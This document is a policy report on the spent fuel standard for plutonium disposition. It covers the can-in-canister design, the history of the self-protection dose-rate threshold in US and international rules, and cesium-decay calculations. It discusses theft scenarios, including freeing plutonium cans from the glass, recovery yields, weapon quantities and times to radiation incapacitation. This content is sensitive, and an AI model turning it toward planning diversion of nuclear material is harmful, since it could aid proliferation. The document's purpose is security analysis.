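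The National Academy of Sciences' 1995 panel had approved a simpler design, with the plutonium and fission products mixed in the glass. The department dropped it for practical reasons, which the Academy described in its 2000 study. The Savannah River Site in South Carolina, a former weapons material complex, already had a plant turning its waste into glass, but that plant's ordinary glass could not hold enough plutonium. A glass that held enough would need processing at around 1,475 degrees Celsius, and cesium escapes as vapor above 1,200. Designing a new melter would have delayed the site's waste cleanup. Engineers also wanted to avoid putting several critical masses of plutonium, each enough to sustain a chain reaction, into one batch of molten glass.

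Separating the ingredients solved these problems. Workers could make the ceramic in glove boxes because it contained no fission products, and the plant could keep pouring its usual glass. Ceramic also lasts longer underground and makes it easier for inspectors to measure the plutonium. The drawback was that the radioactive material now surrounded the plutonium instead of being mixed with it, as it is in spent fuel.

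Stealing one canister would also yield as much plutonium as stealing four to ten ordinary fuel assemblies, enough for about seven weapons at the 4 kilograms per weapon that the 1994 committee used for planning. The panel still rated the canister comparable to the assemblies on dilution, because thieves would have to move a similar total weight for each kilogram of plutonium.

Anyone who got the cans out would have about a tenth as much material to process as in ordinary reprocessing, and far less radiation to deal with. But the ceramic resists the standard chemistry, and they would have no ready-made method to follow. Livermore estimated that at best a little over 70 percent of the plutonium could be recovered, compared with 85 to 90 percent for well-run reprocessing of spent fuel. The panel judged the overall technical difficulty comparable.

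Detection was a clearer weakness. Ordinary reprocessing releases radioactive gases that monitoring equipment can pick up at a distance, while processing the bare ceramic would release none. The panel thought engineers could probably fix this by adding chemical tracers to the canister that would escape when someone opened it. Tracers detected near a storage site could also warn guards of a break-in, making this one of the few changes to the material that would directly help them.

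### Whether the cans would come free

If thieves could remove the cans at the site of a theft, they would have something portable and only weakly radioactive. The first serious warning came from Sandia National Laboratories' *Proliferation Vulnerability Red Team report*, which the Department of Energy commissioned in 1996. In a four-month technical assessment of the department's disposal options, reviewers looked for points where protection might fall below the stored weapons or spent fuel standard. They argued that knowledgeable attackers might separate the cans from the glass quite quickly.

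Livermore, which led the design work, accepted the concern in part. Cochran and colleagues acknowledged one scenario in which the canister might be more vulnerable than spent fuel. They also cited an early draft of a follow-up study by the development team, which found that the form still met the standard given the difficulty, time and cost of recovering the plutonium. They listed ways to strengthen the design, such as fixing the cans to the frame, armoring them, or dispersing the plutonium through the glass in small pieces. The program would use these only if necessary.

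*The spent fuel standard* (1999), a Livermore conference paper, argued that critics read the standard too narrowly, because the Academy had meant people to consider the total effective barrier. On that basis, it judged the plutonium in a canister less accessible and less attractive than the plutonium in commercial spent fuel.

Livermore was right that the standard allows trade-offs, and the panel counted the canister's great weight in its favor. But adding up barriers assumes that thieves have to overcome each of them. In the canister, the bulk, the dilution and nearly all the radiation come from the glass and steel, so thieves who removed the cans from the glass would get rid of all three at once. The same attack on a spent fuel assembly would leave them with smaller pieces of ceramic, still radioactive and with the plutonium just as dilute.

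The panel concluded in its interim report that settling the question would require a substantial program of analysis and tests. Livermore replied that the panel had assessed a superseded design and that the newer one was highly resistant to attack. Some members of the original Sandia team then briefly reviewed the new design, without detailed analysis or tests, and found that the engineers had taken steps consistent with high resistance. They too concluded that high confidence would require detailed analysis and tests.

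The panel considered four possible results of an attack on a canister. If the attack removed only the outer steel, about 2,000 kilograms would remain, with the radiation undiminished, and the canister would be comparable to spent fuel. If much of the glass came away too, both weight and radiation would fall, and the canister could be worse than spent fuel. If the cans came out individually, it would be much worse. An attack violent enough to free the cans might instead scatter the ceramic so widely that thieves could not collect a useful quantity. Livermore thought this result the most likely, and the panel agreed that it would leave the canister comparable to spent fuel.

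The panel found no adequate basis for deciding which of these outcomes were plausible, and rated the barrier anywhere from "comparable" to "much worse." The range matters because on-site separation is one of the most important barriers against thieves. On the scoring sketched above, a rating of "much worse" would lower the canister's score from −2.7 to −7.0, close to that of the standard CANDU assembly, which the panel rejected. The design's developers were the most confident in it, and the independent reviewers had twice asked for tests, so the panel was right to withhold a verdict.

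If the design failed, the panel wanted the department to revisit several alternatives. Engineers could strengthen the frame further, lower the concentration of plutonium, or replace the disks with small pellets spread through the glass. They could also put cesium into the ceramic, which would keep the radiation with the plutonium through the chemical steps, as in spent fuel. Each remedy would complicate production, and a lower concentration would mean more canisters. The panel held that security mattered more than cost, unless the cost became high enough to stop the work.

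### Cesium that might not arrive

A canister could also fail the standard without anyone attacking it. Its dose rate of 500 rem per hour was a forecast for 2018 that assumed each canister would contain about 33,000 curies of cesium-137 in 2008. (A curie measures how fast a radioactive material decays.) That cesium was to come from the liquid waste in Savannah River's underground tanks, but the site had no working way to extract it.

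The General Accounting Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, traced the failure in *Nuclear Waste* (1999). The site had 34 million gallons of waste in its tanks. In 1983 the Department of Energy chose a process that would use a chemical to separate the cesium inside an existing tank. In 1985 it expected to build the facility in three years for $32 million. Operators started it up in 1995, and within months it was releasing benzene, a toxic and explosive gas, much faster than predicted. A catalyst already present in the waste caused the release. The department formally suspended the project in February 1998, after spending about $489 million on the process and its supporting facilities.

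GAO blamed weak management by the contractor, Westinghouse, and weak oversight by the department. Construction had started before the design was complete, and neither organization understood the chemistry well enough. Westinghouse then evaluated 142 possible replacements and narrowed them to four. The department estimated that a new process might not be ready until 2007, and by the time the Academy's panel reported, the estimate was about 2010.

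Cochran and colleagues reported in 1997 that the immobilization plant was due to start work in 2005. On that schedule, workers would have spent the first several years filling canisters with glass that lacked the cesium the panel had counted on. The waste glass plant had been running since 1996 and could keep making glass without the cesium, but the plutonium in those canisters would have had a much weaker radiation barrier.

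Livermore's own target was fixed at more than 100 rem per hour at one meter 30 years after manufacture. The panel's forecast implies about 315 rem per hour at that age, so roughly a third of the planned cesium might have been enough to meet the target. But a canister with that little cesium would give off only about 160 rem per hour at 10 years old, well short of the 500 to 800 for the panel's reference spent fuel.

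The National Academy of Sciences therefore rated the canister's radiation only "conditionally comparable". In its overall verdict, the Academy counted the radiation as comparable and named two conditions, resistance to attack on site and easier detection of processing. The cesium supply was in effect a third condition, and testing the canister could not have shown whether it would be met. MOX did not need a cesium supply, because the reactor creates the fission products inside the fuel.

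The panel warned that the cesium's availability was "by no means guaranteed" and urged the department to take all necessary steps to secure it in time. A separate National Research Council committee had found potential obstacles to every replacement process. It advised the department to ask regulators whether the site could mix the liquid waste into cement and bury it there without removing the cesium if all the processes proved impractical. That would have left no cesium from the tanks' liquid for the canisters.

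## Setting the dose rate at which material counts as self-protecting

Livermore's target for its plutonium canisters, more than 100 rem per hour at one meter, matches the figure that security regulators use to decide when material is self-protecting. An operator whose material exceeds that dose rate can leave out some of the most expensive security measures, so the threshold determines which sites must pay for them.

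The American rule applies to special nuclear material, the legal term for plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium. A site needs the strictest protection if it holds a formula quantity, which is 5,000 grams or more on a weighted scale. Each gram of uranium-235 counts once, provided the uranium is at least 20 percent enriched, and each gram of plutonium or uranium-233 counts two and a half times. Two kilograms of plutonium is therefore enough. Self-protecting material is exempt from this requirement. It must exceed the threshold dose rate and not be readily separable from the other radioactive material that comes with it. Without the second condition, a form like can-in-canister could qualify because of radioactive glass that thieves might be able to remove.

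### The 1969 rule

In April 1979 the staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) briefed the commissioners on a planned Safeguards Upgrade Rule, which would require stronger protection for formula quantities at fuel plants and in transit. The commissioners asked where the threshold of 100 rem per hour at 3 feet had come from, whether it was still valid and whom it affected. Harold Denton, the head of the NRC's reactor regulation office, replied for the staff. In *Report on the Self-Protection Criterion*, he traced the figure to the original federal rule on the physical protection of special nuclear material, published in the Federal Register on April 9, 1969, when the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, was the regulator.

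Denton's account of the rule's purpose came from discussions with four colleagues. They indicated that the regulators who wrote the rule had relied on radiation to deter thieves and had not expected it to incapacitate them. At first the regulators had considered only an unorganized and fairly unsophisticated theft by a single thief.

Recollections after ten years are weak evidence, and people who worked with the rule understood it differently. In a letter to the NRC the previous October, T. G. Williamson, director of the University of Virginia's research reactor, supposed that the rule might be meant to disable a person before he could finish building a weapon (University of Virginia, 1978). In *Special Nuclear Material Self-Protection Criteria Investigation*, the Los Alamos researchers Koelling and Barts (1982) thought regulators had apparently hoped a group of thieves would become too sick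 to carry the fuel away.

Denton's version fits the figure of 100 rem per hour better. In 1967 Los Alamos published a review of accidents in which workers received 800 or 900 rad within moments and stayed on their feet. Anyone who knew about those accidents in 1969 would not have expected that dose rate to stop a thief.

### Organized thieves and power reactor fuel

By 1979 the NRC was planning for several determined and violent people with the right equipment. Denton concluded that 100 rem per hour at 3 feet was "no longer an appropriate self-protection criterion" because the members of such a group would divide the dose among themselves, would probably have shielding, and would be dedicated enough not to care about the radiation.

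He did not extend this criticism to spent fuel from power reactors or to highly radioactive waste. Stealing either without serious injury would take shielded casks, and the staff thought that even a determined terrorist group could not obtain the necessary equipment.

This defense of power reactor fuel relies on the difficulty of the operation, not on the threshold. An assembly 15 years out of the reactor gives off about 20 times the threshold dose rate, so a small change in the threshold would not affect the argument. The argument holds only while the fuel is radioactive enough that thieves need a cask. Denton did not say at what dose rate they would no longer need one, so the commissioners learned that their number was wrong but not what should replace it.

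### Twenty-three reactors that needed the exemption

The threshold mattered most for research reactors, which universities, companies and government laboratories use for experiments, training and testing. Many of them ran on highly enriched uranium in small fuel elements. Denton reported that this fuel generally gave off less than 200 rem per hour at 3 feet and frequently less than 100. He doubted that the fuel was self-protecting in the sense that its radiation would incapacitate anyone.

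Twenty-three such reactors, including those at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the University of Michigan and the National Bureau of Standards, held licenses for more than a formula quantity. Existing rules exempted the fuel in their cores and the irradiated fuel removed from them, whatever its dose rate. The Safeguards Upgrade Rule would remove that exclusion, leaving the 100 rem exemption as their only way to avoid the full protection requirements.

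Denton called the likely effect severe and expected the expense alone to force many of the reactors to shut down. He also expected some operators to run their reactors solely to keep the fuel above the threshold. A long shutdown would let the fuel decay and end the exemption, and any significant increase in the threshold would end it for most of these reactors at once. The commissioners could therefore either keep a threshold that their staff considered obsolete or raise it and probably close much of the country's research reactor fleet. Koelling and Barts agreed that the NRC had to keep some exemption for irradiated fuel as long as 5 kilograms remained the formula quantity.

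Keeping fuel radioactive enough to qualify as self-protecting was expensive. Koelling and Barts worked out the cost for the University of Virginia's reactor. Some of its fuel elements contained half the usual amount of uranium and fell below the threshold sooner, so operators would have to exchange them about three times a year. Each exchange took three people a week of work and required shutting down the reactor. Including the work of confirming dose rates and the lost research income, the total came to about $30,000 a year. The university would also need to stock about $30,000 of spare parts so that a breakdown would not stop the reactor long enough for the fuel to decay below the threshold.

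The rule also worked against radiation safety. The NRC requires operators to keep radiation exposure as low as reasonably achievable, which means letting fuel decay before anyone handles it. In the university's past shipments of old fuel, no worker had received more than about 10 millirem (0.01 rem). Koelling and Barts estimated that shipping fuel at the threshold would raise the exposure to about 1 rem, with about ten people exposed. Fuel kept radioactive enough to deter theft would also release more fission products if saboteurs damaged it.

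Even checking the dose rate was difficult, because research reactors normally store and handle their fuel under water. In June 1978 the NRC asked the American Society for Testing and Materials, which writes technical standards, to develop a way to measure it. Williamson chaired the task force. Researchers at Virginia and Michigan measured irradiated fuel in water and in air, and Koelling calculated how long the fuel's dose rate would take to fall below the threshold.

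### Linking radiation to the amount of material

Williamson's main objection in 1978 was that the rule set a dose rate for each item regardless of how much nuclear material the item held. A thief who needs 5 kilograms receives far more radiation from ten half-kilogram items than from one 5-kilogram item if every item has the same dose rate.

He proposed deriving the dose rate from a total dose. If someone handles 5 kilograms of material for half an hour, and 1,000 rem would incapacitate that person, the material must give off a total of 2,000 rem per hour, or 0.4 rem per hour for each gram. An element containing 250 grams would still need 100 rem per hour, while a lighter one would need less and a heavier one more.

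Under this formula, the University of Virginia's elements, with 162 to 192 grams each, would have needed only about 65 to 77 rem per hour. Elements at the University of Missouri's Columbia reactor held 775 grams and would have needed 310. Williamson thought the few reactors with heavy elements could meet the higher figures because they ran at higher power. He had an interest in the outcome, but his point about quantity was correct, and Koelling and Barts accepted it.

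Williamson's figure for an incapacitating dose was weaker. He relied on medical references that describe vomiting within a few hours of a 1,000 rem dose and death within about two weeks. Such a dose is almost certainly fatal, but it would not disable someone during the half hour of fuel handling assumed in the formula.

### The Los Alamos options

Koelling and Barts examined the technical basis of the exemption in a report commissioned by the NRC and finished in December 1980. They estimated that a careful group stealing a formula quantity of research reactor fuel at the threshold would most likely receive a total of 50 to 100 rem, and that nausea might be the only noticeable effect. They concluded that the figure of 100 rem per hour had "no physical basis" and worked only as a psychological deterrent.

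Raising the threshold to 1,000 rem per hour would not have incapacitated thieves either, although the dose could eventually kill them. Koelling and Barts thought that reliably incapacitating thieves would probably require 10,000 rem per hour, which no research reactor could maintain in its fuel. They therefore advised the NRC to base the exemption on deterrence or detection, and ranked five options by preference.

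| Option | What would earn the exemption | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total dose | Proof that thieves taking a given quantity of fuel would receive a specified dose | Credit for a site's layout and barriers | Little physical meaning in the dose chosen; conflict with staff safety |
| Detection | An alarm at a security office, which thieves could not disable, if anyone moved the fuel | Fuel could decay, so workers would receive less radiation | Several thousand dollars of equipment at many sites |
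| Scaled dose rate | A dose rate that rises with the uranium-235 in each element and its enrichment | A link between radiation and the amount of material | Still derived from 100 rem per hour |
| Existing rule | More than 100 rem per hour at 3 feet | No change for operators | No physical basis; more handling of highly radioactive fuel |
| Recent irradiation | A minimum amount of use in a reactor during the past 12 months | No need to measure dose rates | Dose rates of only 1 to 10 rem per hour |

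The scaled option resembled Williamson's and set the required dose rate, in rem per hour, at 0.57 × m × E², where m is the mass of uranium-235 in an element in grams and E is the enrichment as a fraction. The constant comes from dividing 100 rem per hour by 175 grams, a typical loading. The formula squares enrichment because a chain reaction needs less uranium as enrichment rises. For uranium enriched to 93 percent, it requires about 0.49 rem per hour per gram, slightly more than Williamson's 0.4. Koelling and Barts applied it to 12 reactors. The required dose rate fell for four of them, to as little as 69 rem per hour at the University of Michigan, and rose for the other eight, to as much as 384 at Missouri.

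The last option would have been the easiest to meet. Of the reactors examined, only the one at Virginia Polytechnic Institute would have failed immediately, because it ran for the equivalent of 42 full-power days a year and would have needed 48. But under this option, fuel with a tenth or even a hundredth of the old dose rate would still have counted as self-protecting.

Koelling and Barts put total dose first, although they admitted that any figure chosen for it would have little physical significance. The case for detection looks stronger because detection does not depend on what thieves know or fear, lets workers handle cooler fuel, and brings guards to the site while they can still prevent the theft. But it replaces an intrinsic barrier with an engineered one. At a site that qualified this way, an alarm and a response force would protect the fuel, so the fuel would no longer be self-protecting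 in any meaningful sense.

More than 30 years later, the NRC still set the exemption at 100 rem per hour at 3 feet (Code of Federal Regulations, 2013).

### The Energy Department's derivation

The Department of Energy, which writes its own security rules for the nuclear material it owns, justified the same figure differently. *Used Fuel Storage Security*, a 2010 paper by Durán, Garrett and Garrett from Sandia and Pacific Northwest National Laboratories, describes the reasoning in a 1995 department guide. The department started from the dose thought to kill half the people exposed, estimated at the time to be between 250 and 450 rem, and took the midpoint of 350. It then defined highly radioactive material as material that would deliver this dose within three hours. That requires 117 rem per hour, which the department rounded to 100 rem per hour at one meter, a rate that takes three and a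 half hours to deliver 350 rem.

The threshold depends largely on the assumed three-hour exposure. A one-hour exposure would have given 350 rem per hour, and a ten-minute exposure would have given 2,100. Three hours is a long time to stand a meter from an unshielded source, and a person who did so would still probably live for weeks. The guide appeared 26 years after the 1969 rule, so the department may have been justifying a number already in wide use.

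The two agencies also treat material differently when it stops being self-protecting. The department grades material by how attractive its form would be to a weapon maker, while the NRC looks at the quantity and, for uranium, the enrichment. For example, according to Durán and colleagues, the department would place an unirradiated MOX assembly containing 4.5 percent plutonium in the second of its four protection categories, but the NRC would place it in the highest of its three.

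The same difference affects old spent fuel. A large light-water assembly contains about 6 kilograms of plutonium, which counts as 15,000 grams under the NRC formula, or three formula quantities. The smaller type contains about 2.5 kilograms, which counts as 6,250 grams. Without the exemption, a single assembly of either type would fall into the NRC's highest category, along with separated plutonium. Durán and colleagues warned that stored fuel could move into that category as it decayed.

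### The international threshold and its categories

The International Atomic Energy Agency publishes its recommendations on physical protection as INFCIRC/225. Since 1975 the agency has set the threshold for self-protection at 1 gray per hour at one meter, without shielding, which for gamma rays equals 100 rem per hour. The fifth revision, published in 2011, keeps this threshold and uses it to assign material to one of three protection categories.

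Category I requires the most protection and includes 2 kilograms or more of unirradiated plutonium, or 5 kilograms or more of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Category II covers smaller amounts of these materials, down to 500 grams of plutonium or 1 kilogram of uranium-235, and Category III covers even smaller amounts. Category I material has to stay in an inner area within the site's protected area, while Category II material only has to be in the protected area.

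Fuel that was in Category I or II before irradiation may drop one category while its radiation exceeds 1 gray per hour. A research reactor core with 6 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched fuel would start in Category I and could move to Category II after irradiation. Once its dose rate falls to 1 gray per hour or below, it counts as unirradiated under the agency's table and returns to Category I. The material is still just as useful to a weapon maker, but its owner must now provide the protection that the radiation had replaced.

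Fresh low-enriched uranium fuel for power reactors is normally in Category III, but the table recommends Category II for the same fuel after irradiation, when it contains plutonium. If the fuel's radiation later falls below the threshold, a literal reading of the table would put any assembly with more than 2 kilograms of plutonium in Category I. However, the agency's recommendations let governments assign irradiated fuel to a different category after evaluating the circumstances.

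The same dose rate appears in the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, a treaty that obliges its members to protect nuclear material during international transport. A country can set a stricter threshold at home, but changing the common figure would require other countries to agree.

### Deterring, killing and incapacitating

The threshold in the 1969 rule was meant to deter a thief, the Energy Department derived its threshold from a lethal dose, and Williamson's was meant to incapacitate a thief.

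Deterrence depends on what the thief believes before the theft, and no dose rate is certain to deter people who accept the risk of death. Koelling and Barts noted the public's alarm at even small releases from power plants and thought that would-be thieves might share some of it. Uncertainty about the dose could add to the effect, since a storage pool usually holds some highly radioactive fuel elements and some that have decayed considerably. But they also argued that anyone clever enough to steal the fuel must be assumed to understand its radiation. That weakens the case for deterrence at 100 rem per hour, because such a thief would know that the dose was unlikely to disable him.

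A lethal threshold has a firmer medical basis, but the radiation would kill thieves too late to stop the theft. The threshold's practical value is as a stronger deterrent to people who know about the danger and want to live.

Incapacitation is the only aim that would physically stop a determined thief, and it takes a far larger dose than most people would guess. Koelling and Barts reviewed accidents in which workers received enormous doses. In 1945 a Los Alamos worker received about 800 rad when material he was stacking started a chain reaction. He took the stack apart and lived another 28 days. In 1964 a worker at a uranium recovery plant received about 10,000 rad in a similar accident. The burst threw him to the floor, but he got up, ran about 200 yards to an emergency building and died 49 hours later.

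Military research gave comparable figures. Koelling and Barts cited US government tests on mammals, reported in a Scientific American article on the neutron bomb. A dose of 8,000 rad would incapacitate a person within five minutes and leave him unable to do demanding physical work until he died. A dose of 3,000 rad would also take effect within five minutes, but the victim might partly recover within half an hour and live for several days.

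Oak Ridge National Laboratory made the main case for a higher figure in a 2005 report on spent fuel from research reactors. The report, *Radiation Effects on Personnel Capability* by Coates, Broadhead and colleagues, defined self-protection as radiation that prevents a person from completing a task. According to Durán and colleagues, the Oak Ridge team found that 10,000 rad per hour at one meter significantly affected a thief's performance and "offered limited self-protection (in the range of minutes)". That dose rate is 100 times the regulatory threshold and matches the estimate Koelling and Barts reached 25 years earlier.

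The two studies agree, so the order of magnitude is fairly reliable, but 10,000 is not a precise boundary. People respond differently to radiation, the human evidence comes from a few accidents, and a thief's dose depends on how close he gets to the material and how long he stays there. The times below assume an unshielded person one meter away.

| Dose rate at one meter | 450 rem, fatal to about half | 3,000 rem, may disable for a time | 8,000 rem, disables until death |
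|---|---|---|---|
| 100 rem per hour | 4.5 hours | 30 hours | 80 hours |
| 1,000 rem per hour | 27 minutes | 3 hours | 8 hours |
| 10,000 rem per hour | Under 3 minutes | 18 minutes | 48 minutes |

At the existing threshold, the material would take more than a day to disable a thief who stayed beside it. Even at 10,000 rem per hour, he would have some minutes to act, which is presumably why the Oak Ridge team called the protection limited.

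### What a higher threshold would reclassify

Almost all spent fuel from light-water power reactors stays above a threshold of 100 rem per hour for several decades to more than a century after it leaves the reactor. Smaller items fall below the threshold much sooner. The standard CANDU MOX assembly that the National Academy of Sciences rejected would give off about 50 rem per hour at 10 years old, so it would already have lost the exemption.

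Raising the threshold to 1,000 rem per hour would remove the exemption from much of the existing stock. The Academy's reference assembly, at 30 years old, gives off 500 to 800 rem per hour. A can-in-canister would give off about 500 at 10 years, even with all its planned cesium. Spent light-water MOX of the same age would exceed the threshold, at 1,000 to 1,500, but not for long. Koelling and Barts found that only a few research reactors could irradiate their fuel enough for it to give off 1,000 rem per hour a few months after shutdown.

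A threshold of 10,000 would nearly eliminate the exemption. Durán and colleagues calculated that commercial fuel falls below that level within its first decade out of the reactor, and Koelling and Barts had already ruled out that level for research reactors. If regulators aimed for incapacitation, they would have to protect nearly all spent fuel as though its radiation offered no defense.

That would be expensive for power companies and could force research reactors to close, yet the benefit would differ greatly between the two kinds of fuel. A large power reactor assembly is heavy and its plutonium is dilute, so it is hard to steal and use even when thieves can tolerate the radiation. Research reactor fuel lacks these advantages. Coates and Broadhead's *Characteristics and Dose Levels for Spent Reactor Fuels* (2007) described the smaller assemblies as the harder case, because they give off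 less radiation, are easier to handle and often contain more highly enriched uranium.

Raising the threshold would therefore stop the rule from overrating radiation, but it would also put more heavy assemblies with about 1 percent plutonium on the same level as separated plutonium under the NRC's categories. A better rule would give less credit for radiation and more for bulk and dilution, as the Energy Department already does in part when it grades material by form. For fuel in very long storage, Durán and colleagues similarly recommended giving no credit for self-protection and basing security on the fuel's form and composition.

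### The rule in force in 2026

The NRC reworded the exemption between the 2013 and 2014 editions of its regulations but did not adopt any of the higher figures. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) replaced 100 rem per hour at 3 feet with 1 gray (100 rad) per hour at one meter (3.3 feet).

Moving the measuring point from 3 feet to one meter made the threshold slightly stricter. Radiation from a small source falls with the square of the distance, so an element giving 100 rem per hour at 3 feet gives only about 84 at one meter. It would need to give about 120 at 3 feet to meet the new threshold. The difference is smaller for a long fuel assembly, whose radiation weakens less quickly with distance. The change from rem to rad also removed the extra weight that rem gives to neutrons, which matters little for fuel whose dose comes mainly from gamma rays.

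The NRC's *Exemptions for certain quantities and kinds of special nuclear material* keeps this wording. Material that exceeds the threshold and is not readily separable from other radioactive material is exempt from the fitness-for-duty rules, such as those on drug and alcohol testing, and from eight sections of the security regulations. Those sections contain the main requirements for guarding formula quantities on site and in transit. Other rules still apply to spent fuel, including those against sabotage.

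Recent federal decisions have mostly aimed to simplify security rules. In February 2026 the NRC dropped three rulemakings meant to strengthen security for spent fuel and a future underground repository, one of them dating from 2007. Nuclear News' *NRC ends work on three proposed rules for securing spent fuel* (2026) reported that the agency cited, among other reasons, a change in priorities after President Trump's Executive Order 14300, which called for reform of the NRC.

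On June 23 the NRC (2026) proposed a broad revision of its security rules for power reactors and spent fuel storage, replacing many detailed requirements with performance standards. In its announcement, the agency emphasized credible risks and lower costs for operators and did not mention the self-protection threshold. The comment period closed on July 27. In its *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which promotes advanced reactors, listed January 12, 2027, as the expected date of the final rule. As of December 2026, the American threshold is therefore still 1 gray per hour at one meter, the same as the international one.

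## Calculating when the radiation falls below the threshold

When a fuel assembly stops being self-protecting depends on its current dose rate and how fast it falls. For fuel more than about 30 years out of the reactor, the fall is almost entirely due to the decay of cesium-137, so it is simple to calculate. The current dose rate is harder to determine, and published estimates for the same kind of fuel have differed by a factor of about three.

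### The half-life rule

With cesium-137's half-life of 30 years, an assembly that gives off D rem per hour now will, after t years, give off

D × (1/2)^(t/30)

Setting this equal to the threshold T and solving for t gives the time until the assembly crosses the threshold:

t = 30 × log₂(D/T)

The base-2 logarithm of D/T is the number of times D has to be halved to reach T. A ratio of 2 takes one halving, a ratio of 4 takes two, and a ratio of 8 takes three.

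The formula suits the National Academy of Sciences' 30-year-old reference fuel well. That fuel had a burnup, or heat released per tonne of uranium, of 33,000 megawatt-days. One meter from the middle of an assembly's side, the dose rate was about 800 rem per hour for an assembly from a pressurized-water reactor, which keeps its cooling water under enough pressure to stop it boiling. It was about 500 rem per hour for the smaller assembly from a boiling-water reactor.

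The pressurized-water assembly's dose rate starts at eight times the threshold of 100 rem per hour, so it reaches the threshold after three halvings, or 90 years, at age 120. The boiling-water assembly's dose rate starts at five times the threshold. The base-2 logarithm of 5 is about 2.32, so it reaches the threshold after about 2.32 halvings, or 70 years, at about age 100.

A given percentage error in the starting dose rate shifts the date when the fuel falls below the threshold by the same number of years, however radioactive the fuel is. If the true dose rate is half the assumed one, the fuel falls below the threshold 30 years sooner. If it is 10 percent lower, the fuel does so between four and five years sooner. Doubling the threshold has the same effect as halving the dose rate.

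### Why cesium sets the pace, and when it does not

Cesium-137 itself emits little penetrating radiation, but it decays into an excited form of barium that emits a gamma ray within minutes. The French atomic energy commission, CEA, calculated the quantities for the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Benchmark on Dose Rate Calculations for Irradiated Assembly* (2023). A pressurized-water assembly with the Academy's burnup holds 573 grams of cesium-137 when it leaves the reactor and 287 grams 30 years later. At that point it holds only about 44 micrograms of the barium, but decaying cesium constantly replaces it, so the dose rate falls with the amount of cesium.

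Strontium-90, another fission product, adds a little to the radiation through the X-rays that its decay produces in the fuel. Its half-life is about 29 years, so it barely changes the rule.

Younger fuel also contains shorter-lived sources of radiation. Cesium-134 has a half-life of about two years, europium-154 less than nine years, and cobalt-60, which forms in the assembly's metal parts, 5.3 years. While these contribute to the dose rate, it falls faster than the formula predicts.

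Cesium-137 dominates the dose rate from about 5 years after discharge, but for a while the decay of other sources makes it fall faster than it would from cesium decay alone. In slides from 2010, Durán and colleagues wrote that the dose rate tracks cesium decay only after about 20 to 30 years. The Nuclear Energy Agency gives 1,440 rem per hour for a spent MOX assembly at 10 years and 637 at 30, a drop by a factor of 2.3. Cesium decay alone would have reduced the dose rate by a factor of 1.6.

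Starting the formula too early can therefore give a badly wrong date. The average result in the agency's benchmark for ordinary fuel was 3,220 rem per hour at 3.7 years and 580 at 30 years. The formula puts the crossing at age 106 if it starts from the later figure, but at age 154, almost 50 years too late, if it starts from the earlier one. Someone with two measurements of the same assembly can check for this mistake. Cesium decay alone lowers the dose rate by 21 percent in ten years, so a faster drop means that the formula does not yet apply.

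For the same reason, the formula cannot show when the dose rate falls below a much higher threshold. For 10,000 rem per hour, the level that researchers have linked to incapacitation, it gives a date 79 years before the Academy's pressurized-water assembly left the reactor. The benchmark average of 3,220 rem per hour at 3.7 years implies that fuel of ordinary burnup drops below 10,000 before it is four years old, well within the decade that Durán and colleagues calculated.

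The formula also fails for very old fuel, because plutonium and other heavy elements decay far more slowly than cesium. But their radiation is too weak to have much effect on when the dose rate falls below the threshold. Neutrons from the 30-year-old MOX assembly, for example, add less than 1 rem per hour to its dose rate of 637 rem per hour.

### Livermore's curves and their extension

For many years, the usual source for spent fuel dose rates was a Livermore study by Lloyd, Sheaffer and Sutcliffe, *Dose rate estimates from irradiated light-water-reactor fuel assemblies in air* (1994). It covered pressurized-water and boiling-water assemblies at several distances and in several directions. For a pressurized-water assembly with a burnup of 30,000 megawatt-days per tonne, the dose rate at one meter fell from about 19,800 rem per hour after one year to 788 after 50 years, according to Pergreffi,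 Padoani and Meloni (2019) of the Italian research agency ENEA.

Livermore's curves stopped at 50 years. In 2010 Durán and colleagues extended them to 200 years to find out how long fuel in very long storage would stay self-protecting. Boiling-water fuel fell below the threshold at about 100 years and pressurized-water fuel at 120 to 150 years, with higher-burnup fuel taking longer. The half-life formula gives a similar result: an assembly that gives off 788 rem per hour at age 50 falls to 100 rem per hour at about age 139.

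Higher burnup raises the dose rate because each atom that splits adds fission products to the fuel. At 30 years, the Livermore figures for pressurized-water fuel were 1,300 rem per hour at a burnup of 30,000 and 1,520 at 35,000. Burnup and dose rate both rose by 17 percent, so the dose rate falls below the threshold about seven years later.

The Academy's reference burnup of 33,000 is low for pressurized-water fuel. According to a footnote in its report, about 85 percent of the pressurized-water assemblies in American storage in 1994 had burnups between 35,000 and 50,000. Scaling the reference case up to 50,000 delays the crossing by 18 years, to about age 138. The oldest assemblies tend to have the lowest burnup, so their radiation falls below the threshold sooner, both because it has been decaying longer and because it started lower.

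### The recalculation that came out lower

Durán's team extended the old curves, and colleagues at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory recalculated the dose rates with newer programs. The preliminary recalculated rates were about half of Livermore's.

Part of the gap came from the last step of the calculation. A program works out how many gamma rays of each energy pass through a point every second, then multiplies those numbers by conversion factors from a published standard to get the dose a person there would receive. The American standard dates from 1977 and was revised in 1991. Updated conversion factors accounted for a factor of about 1.5, and the team had not yet explained the rest.

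In the half-life formula, a factor of two corresponds to 30 years. The conversion factors account for about 18 of those years, and the other 12 are unexplained. Durán and colleagues' slides give a new crossing date of about 70 years, without separating the two types of reactor. The 70-year figure fits boiling-water fuel, whose date moves from 100 years to 70. Pressurized-water fuel would move only to between 90 and 120 years, so the figure is best read as the date for the weaker assemblies.

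### Nine institutes calculate the same assembly

A 2014 comparison by Argonne National Laboratory and CEA gave an even lower dose rate, about a third of the Livermore figure for 30-year-old fuel. The intergovernmental Nuclear Energy Agency then organized a wider comparison. Nine institutes from eight countries calculated the dose rate of a pressurized-water uranium assembly with a burnup of 33,000, and most also calculated that of a MOX assembly with a burnup of 60,000. Each used its own programs and data to calculate what the fuel contained, how it decayed and how much radiation reached a point one meter away.

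For the uranium assembly at 30 years, the average dose rate was 580 rem per hour with the 1977 conversion factors and 460 with the 1991 factors. Individual results ranged from 410 to 790. Livermore's older study had calculated 1,300 to 1,520 rem per hour. The Nuclear Energy Agency attributed much of the difference to Livermore's use of MicroShield, a program engineers normally use to design shielding. The Livermore team had also deliberately chosen high values for the radiation that air scatters back toward a person.

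Those choices are cautious for protecting workers, because overestimating the radiation leads to thicker shielding, but an overestimate delays the posting of guards when it is used to decide whether fuel protects itself. The agency advised against using MicroShield for that decision.

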